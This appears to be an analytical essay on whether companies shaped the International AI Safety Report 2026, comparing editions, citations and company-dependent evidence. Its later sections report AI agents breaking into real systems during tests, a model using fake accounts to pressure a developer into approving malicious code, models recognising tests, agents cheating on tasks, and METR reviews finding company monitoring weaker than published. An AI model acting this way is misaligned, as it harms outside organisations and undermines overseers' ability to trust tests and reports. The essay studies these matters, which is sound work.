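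The new section on human autonomy does not fit either charge. It covers the loss of skills, people's tendency to trust automated answers too much, and "AI companions", apps designed for emotional conversation that tens of millions of people use. In one clinical study it describes, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. *Brainrot* had named the loss of skills as an overlooked risk. The section deals with effects of products that companies sell today, so a company trying to direct attention to the distant future is very unlikely to have asked for it.

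The definition of emerging risks does not settle which topics belong in the Report, so somebody had to decide what counted as emerging. The Report kept its section on scams and fake sexual images, although Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust. It dropped the section on energy use, although the 2025 edition had linked the growth in energy use to the computing power behind the newest capabilities.

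### Market concentration

Developers have a direct interest in what the Report says about market concentration, because the topic is their own power.

The 2024 edition called the industry's tendency towards concentration "particularly concerning", because AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before. In the matching sentence, the 2025 edition stated that a few companies "will likely dominate decision-making" about the technology, but did not call this concerning. A company reviewer might have asked for the change, or an editor might have wanted fewer value judgements in a scientific review.

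The rest of the section became more detailed but no less critical of companies. It grew from little more than a page to five. The later edition added that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67% of cloud computing, even though Microsoft and Google DeepMind both reviewed it. It also warned that small firms become takeover targets for dominant companies "seeking to eliminate competition" or expand their AI capabilities.

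The 2025 section covered a technical problem and a political one. If hospitals and banks all rely on the same model, a single fault can disrupt them all at once. If a few companies control the leading models, their decisions affect everyone. The 2026 Report moved the technical problem to the chapter on risk management but had no separate section on companies' power.

The new edition of the Report also does not announce this change clearly. A footnote says the 2025 edition had covered other "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". This list may not be meant to be complete, but it omits both market concentration and the global AI divide. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, included "concentration of power" among the challenges the new edition reviews, although no section has that title.

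Of the six cuts, this one probably suits large developers best, and the writers gave no specific reason for it. Those are good reasons to ask who wanted it, but the global AI divide was also cut without a specific reason, and developers had less at stake in that cut.

### Why the scope narrowed

Company comments on the draft probably came too late to cause the narrowing. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and the team most likely decided to drop six topics then. The listed industry reviewers saw a consolidated draft, which must have come later. Eleven of them had also reviewed the 2025 edition, which kept all six topics. However, Bengio wrote in his foreword that the narrowing followed "extensive consultation", but did not say with whom. Companies could have asked for a narrower Report then, before anyone had drafted it.

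Bengio justified the change by arguing that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would complement other efforts, including the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel did take up some of the dropped subjects, and Xinhua lists environmental implications among the seven domains of the panel's preliminary report. The UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, after the Report's planning phase, but Bengio's team could have anticipated it because governments had to negotiate the resolution first.

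The two bodies' work still overlapped. The panel's domains also include security, economic effects and human autonomy, all of which the Report kept or added. In September 2026 the panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, as co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The brief came after the Report's publication, so it gives no reason to doubt Bengio's sincerity. But the wish to complement the UN panel cannot explain why the Report kept some topics and dropped others.

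Governments could formally influence the choice through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate. The panel "shapes the scope of the report", according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. In February 2025, the month planning began, the British government renamed AISI and said the institute would now focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias. The 2026 edition, whose secretariat includes AISI staff, has no section on bias and has a new heading on criminal activity.

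However, a focus on security does not explain the section on autonomy or why the Report kept its section on jobs. The US government reportedly wanted the Paris statement to leave out both existential risk and AI's environmental impact. That does not explain the changes either, because the Report dropped its environment section but gave loss of control a larger share. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether any government asked for a narrower scope. The UK government's web page on Bengio's Report said only that the second publication would "build on the content of the first".

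The writing team also changed. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl became the lead writers, and several specialists in the dropped topics were no longer in the group, including Emma Strubell, who studies AI's energy use, and Shayne Longpre, who studies the sources and licences of training data. Chinasa Okolo left too. She had complained after Bletchley that people discussing frontier models ignored data labellers, and both editions she worked on described those workers' conditions. The new writers included a researcher from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The new team may have chosen different topics because its members had different interests, or Bengio may have picked writers to suit a scope he had already settled.

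The writers also had a practical reason to shorten the Report. Bengio warned in 2024 of a trade-off between breadth and depth, and in 2026 he wanted the Report to be more accessible. The conclusion begins on page 214 of the 2025 edition and page 146 of the 2026 edition.

The best-supported explanation is that Bengio and his team decided on the change during planning, possibly with encouragement from governments. The main evidence that companies influenced it is that it suits them, but it would suit them even if none had asked for it.

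### Passages that companies would not be expected to want

The 2026 edition also contains criticism that a company with control over the text would probably have removed. Bengio and colleagues wrote that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". Models now more often recognise tests and find loopholes in them, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Companies rely partly on these tests to decide whether to release a model. The Report also states that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

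Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks, but the International AI Safety Report found that most risk management remained voluntary. It also reported that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

The 2026 Report dropped the copyright section but kept some criticism of developers for not disclosing their training data. The 2025 Report explained that fear of lawsuits discouraged disclosure. The 2026 Report said that nondisclosure can "conceal problematic practices", including training on copyrighted or unlicensed data. This is arguably harsher, although the 2026 Report also listed legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as security.

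Competition is another example. The interim report warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety, as did British officials in their discussion paper for Bletchley. Two years later, the Report made a similar argument under the heading "Market failures", citing victims of fake sexual images as an example of people who suffer harms that the company does not.

Some of this is compatible with companies' interests. A developer that opposes binding rules may be happy for readers to learn that voluntary measures are normal, and could argue that if tests are unreliable, governments should not yet write them into law. The point about competition resembles the reason Anthropic and OpenAI gave for loosening their safety policies. Anthropic had also asked governments to enforce transparency about safety plans, so it had little reason to object to the Report's statement that most measures were voluntary.

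The criticism of testing is the strongest evidence against company control, because it casts doubt on the safety claims of every developer that tests its own models, whatever its view of regulation.

### Open-weight models

The companies that reviewed the Report disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta and Hugging Face have promoted them, while Anthropic keeps its models' weights private. If one side had prevailed in private, later editions should have moved closer to its position on these models.

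| Edition | Place in the text | Approach to the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, 2024 | Part of a section on factors behind many risks | Benefits and dangers, with no overall assessment |
| 2025 | Eight pages in the chapter on risks | "High-level consensus" on judging marginal risk |
| 2026 | Six pages in the chapter on risk management | Marginal risk as "one approach" that is "complex in practice" |

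Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This measure tends to help companies that publish weights, because a new model often adds little to those already available. But small additions can accumulate. If ten releases in a row each make successful attacks 5% more common, attacks end up about 63% more common. Both full editions warned about this effect. In the 2026 edition, the section's key points no longer presented marginal risk as a matter of consensus, a small move away from the open developers' side.

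The 2025 section already included points that were probably unwelcome to Meta. The International AI Safety Report argued that a company that releases open models can see its technology become an industry standard and then use outsiders' improvements for free, and gave Meta's Llama models as an example. It said it was unclear whether open releases would reduce market concentration among developers in the long run. It also cited studies linking open image generators such as Stable Diffusion to a significant rise in sexual images made without consent and in child abuse material.

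The 2026 section has less on competition and more on safeguards. The evidence gap it identifies is now whether technical defences against misuse work in practice, rather than the effect on markets. The Report says it makes no specific policy recommendations, but one sentence comes close. To avoid catastrophic harm, Bengio and colleagues wrote, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks", and should do extra testing because users can remove the safeguards.

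Developers of closed models might welcome that sentence, but other parts of the section are less favourable to them. The Report called open weights critical for wider global participation in AI development, and added a box on the risk that closed models could be stolen. According to the box, data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and some developers had made no public security commitments.

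A simpler explanation for the more cautious treatment is that the technology had advanced. By early 2026 the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so releasing one could do more damage than in 2024. OpenAI had also released its first open-weight models since 2019, which gave it an interest on both sides of the dispute.

### Caution, tone and published criticism

A company wary of regulation would have more reason to welcome a change in how the Report discussed early action. The interim edition said in its conclusion that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing AI's risks. Under this principle, people should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty.

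By 2025 the key findings described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm. The 2026 Report strengthened the warning about haste, stating that early policies might be "ineffective or even harmful".

The change coincides with the arrival of company reviewers, and it gives governments a reason to hesitate. But the precautionary principle is a view about policy, so scientists who wanted to avoid recommendations had a reason to stop relying on it. The 2025 Report also said that some early warning and risk management systems might ease the dilemma. Its examples included systems that require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model, which a lobbyist would have been unlikely to suggest.

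Before companies reviewed any draft, Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish government's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, had asked for a milder tone. He recorded his disagreement in the interim edition, whose general tone he found "excessively negative". He worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the Report's effect on policymakers.

Seoighe also wanted future editions to say more about AI's effects on education, information and democracy, and to cover regulation as well as technical remedies. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments "a significant omission". These criticisms are closer to those of campaigners who thought official discussions of AI neglected people's rights, whereas his earlier complaint would please a company worried about its products' reputation.

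Bengio wrote in his note to the interim edition that a balanced account had been "especially important" to him, and in his foreword he accepted that the team had probably missed some perspectives and evidence. The 2025 text then changed in ways that fit Seoighe's first complaint. It acknowledges that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and stresses that people's choices will determine AI's future. It also says that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications", a claim missing from the matching passage of the interim edition.

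His request for broader coverage was less successful in 2026, when the Report left wider concerns such as human rights and fairness largely to other assessments. The Report did mention human rights assessments in a table of methods, where it noted that the EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems.

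## How much the Report's technical accuracy depends on companies

Comparing editions shows which topics the Report's writers chose, but not whether their statements were true. Companies can affect accuracy by correcting drafts and by publishing findings that the writers cite. Readers can count the citations in the reference list, but they can't see the corrections.

### Corrections to the draft

Bengio and colleagues did not publish the industry reviewers' comments, so outsiders cannot count the errors that companies caught. A lead writer could recall examples but not a total, and could not identify mistakes that a company noticed but did not report because they made the company look good.

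METR provides another model, besides the IPCC, for a more open record. In May 2026 it published an original and an updated review of what Anthropic had written in February about the risk of AI automating research (METR, 2026). An appendix to each version described the process and the differences between the two. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report in line with the updated review. In that case an outsider was correcting a company, whereas companies comment on the Report, but a similar appendix to the Report would let readers see what those comments had changed.

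### The references on cyberattacks

The cyberattack section of the 2026 edition is a good place to measure how much the writers relied on company publications, because companies, universities and governments all study the subject. The section cites 92 different works in its text, charts, table and box.

The table below covers the 92 works cited in the section, counting each once. The Report uses an asterisk to mark works with an industry affiliation, and 32 of the 92 have one. The table divides those 32 between AI developers and security companies, and sorts the rest by publisher or by the authors' main affiliations. Google and Microsoft count as developers, though they also sell security products.

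| Who issued the work | Works cited | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 23 | 25% |
| Security companies | 9 | 10% |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies, including AISI | 12 | 13% |
| Independent evaluators | 3 | 3% |
| Think tanks and non-profits | 8 | 9% |
| Universities and mixed research teams | 35 | 38% |
| Not classified | 2 | 2% |

Anthropic issued eight of the developers' 23 works, Google five, OpenAI four and Microsoft three. Meta and Amazon issued one each, and researchers from several developers wrote the last one together. AISI issued three works and the independent evaluators together issued three, which combined is fewer than Anthropic issued. Another reader might classify a few works differently between universities and think tanks, but this would not change the industry total.

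Nearly two thirds of the references come from outside industry, so the Report does not simply repeat what companies said. But the balance varies by subject. Outsiders supplied much of the evidence on what AI systems can do in tests. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the competition in which one system found 77% of the software flaws the organisers had planted. Of the four benchmarks in the section's main chart, three come from universities or public research institutes and one from Meta. Developers supplied most of the evidence on how attackers use AI in practice.

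The count also misses indirect dependence. A university team can study a closed model only on the terms its developer offers, and AISI needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

Company tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found, by adding software that helps the model use tools and plan. One of their two sources is XBOW, a security company that reported doubling GPT-5's performance. XBOW sells such software, so it had a reason to publicise the result.

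There seems to be no published analysis of the Report's citations as a whole. A broader study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), found that AI papers funded by large technology companies are cited more than others and are more insular in what they cite. A reviewer who finds sources by following references may therefore see a disproportionate amount of industry-funded work, even if no company suggests any of it.

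### Criminals and states using AI in cyberattacks

The International AI Safety Report states in its executive summary that criminal groups and state-associated attackers "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations". In the body of the Report, the sentences about state-linked hackers cite only reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The body attributes the finding to "security analyses conducted by AI developers", but the executive summary omits this attribution.

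Much of this evidence could only have come from a developer. A company that runs a closed model can see when a user asks for help with malware, follow that user's requests over several weeks and compare them with those from other accounts. The victim of an attack sees the malware but often cannot tell whether an AI system wrote it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, a figure that no victim could have calculated.

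Outsiders have confirmed parts of the claim. The security company CrowdStrike found a script for destroying data that a language model had probably written, and the EU's diplomatic service reported that AI helps foreign actors produce inauthentic content cheaply. Google described malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, and other analysts can check this if they obtain a sample. Security companies profit from fear of attacks, so their agreement with developers is weaker evidence than a government investigation would be. The Report also warns that such sources are rarely enough to conclude with confidence that AI caused a trend.

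Developers' reports are also incomplete because an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no record with any provider. If many attackers do this, the published evidence will overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models.

By late 2026 the general claim still looked sound, but later events had undercut a related statement. The Report had stated that there were no reports of AI systems carrying out complete real-world cyberattacks without human help. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four incidents, none involving a criminal or state, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

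One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, the month before the Report came out. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed it. The incident came to light in August because staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Even a candid reviewer from Anthropic could not have told the Report's writers about the January incident before publication, because the company did not yet know about it.

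### Safeguards after tests for biological risk

Bengio and colleagues cite five documents to support the claim that inconclusive tests for biological risk led developers to add safeguards in 2025, and all five come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The claim covers both the developers' decision to add safeguards and their reason for it. Outsiders can check that a model has safeguards by asking it dangerous questions, and some have. Researchers got past filters by saying they needed the information for legitimate work, or by using alternative terms. AISI also found weaknesses in GPT-5. But only the developers could know which of their test results led them to add the safeguards.

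Those results were uncertain. OpenAI called its safeguards "precautionary" because it lacked definitive evidence that its models could cause severe harm. Anthropic applied stricter rules to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning. The Report's summary preserves this uncertainty by saying that developers "could not exclude" the danger.

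Other researchers have confirmed that models have relevant knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. That does not establish that a novice could make a weapon with its help. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that equipment, regulated materials and complicated procedures are still serious obstacles.

The best test would be an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. But studies of real weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers often use harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the evidence about states' use of AI is also classified.

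By October 2026 the concern had grown. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" and reports his statement that it had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This goes further than saying that tests could not rule out the danger. Amodei was answering a critic and listing costly things Anthropic had done for safety, so he had a reason to stress how serious the threat was. His statement is also another company account of tests that outsiders would struggle to repeat.

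### The length of tasks that agents can complete

Outsiders can measure the length of programming tasks that AI agents can complete, and METR makes the best-known estimates. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level. Developers know the results first for their unreleased models, but anyone with enough money and technical skill can repeat the work once a model is public.

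Of the four claims, the Report's figure of about half an hour therefore depends least on companies' own accounts. It was out of date almost immediately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a period that began on 16 February, 13 days after the Report appeared. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, agents could by then complete tasks of more than two days, at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

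The gap between half an hour and two days overstates the progress. Bengio and colleagues wrote about tasks that agents complete "reliably", whereas METR's headline figures usually give the length of task that an agent completes half the time. URIBurner also reports that 16% of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Even so, a reader who relied on the Report in the spring of 2026 would have underestimated what agents could do.

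Company cooperation still helped METR study systems that the public might not see for months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's exercise, which examined the agents they used internally. METR chose the measurements itself.

### Models that recognise tests

The fourth claim is that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes test results less reliable. Researchers outside the companies can look for this ability by comparing a released model's behaviour in an obvious test and a realistic one. Developers have a large advantage because they can study how they trained the model and what happens inside it, and they hold the records of how it behaves with real customers. Without those records, outsiders can compare a model's behaviour across tests but not with its behaviour in real use.

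AISI and Anthropic have both studied a recent security exercise in which AISI asked the Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

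AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about why. Better training might have made the newer models safer, or the models might have detected that they were being tested. The results would be less trustworthy in the second case.

By late 2026, outsiders had confirmed that the problem exists, but not how large it is. Anthropic was also unsure, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe". More company data would help narrow the range, but the companies are not withholding a settled answer.

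### What METR learned from withheld evidence

Anthropic wrote two versions of its August risk report, a public one and a fuller internal one. METR read the internal version, so its reviews are a rare chance to see how much difference unpublished evidence makes.

In October, METR staff assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' or users' intentions, was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident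 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version might have reached the same conclusion about July's models, but would have trusted the monitoring too much. That matters for later models, because safety depends more on monitoring as models become more capable.

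Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and did not see the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. The company removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing from it but did not alter the review's conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the internal version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators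 that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

The public sentence was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, but it was misleading because most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company was safely below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

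These cases show why it is risky to rely on what companies publish and why access to what they know is valuable. The Report's writers summarise published research. In September 2026, they could have copied Anthropic's sentence exactly, cited it correctly and still misinformed their readers. An industry reviewer could have warned them, but only if the company had volunteered a less convenient account than the one it had just published. An independent assessor with access does not have to wait for the company to volunteer that account.

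After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, researchers from Redwood Research and METR examined about 1,300 very long transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that their major findings emerged only once OpenAI had supplied more complete data. The AI models they used to help analyse the material also repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident. With only partial access, the researchers could therefore have produced a detailed account that missed much of what mattered.

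Private evidence sometimes supports the public account. In March 2026, after reading an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the evidence was generally clearly represented. Companies also publish things that embarrass them. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gave the company credit for such disclosures, presuming that it had not silently left out anything worse. Readers of the public report have to make the same presumption, which METR could partly check.

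Access also has a drawback for the public, who have to trust the assessor. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published study of Anthropic's research speed, to avoid revealing information that could speed up its competitors. That is a reasonable concern, and a safety-minded reader might share it. METR could disclose the cuts and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

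METR (2026) considers the bargain worthwhile. In a June progress report, it said deeper access had let it state an upper limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the document for its supporters, so it presents the work favorably, but the October and November reviews give specific examples of what access can reveal.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRのの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The Report could cite findings from such teams instead of a company's own summary. But Anthropic still decides whom to admit, and it could withdraw METR's access, just as it has withheld models from AISI.
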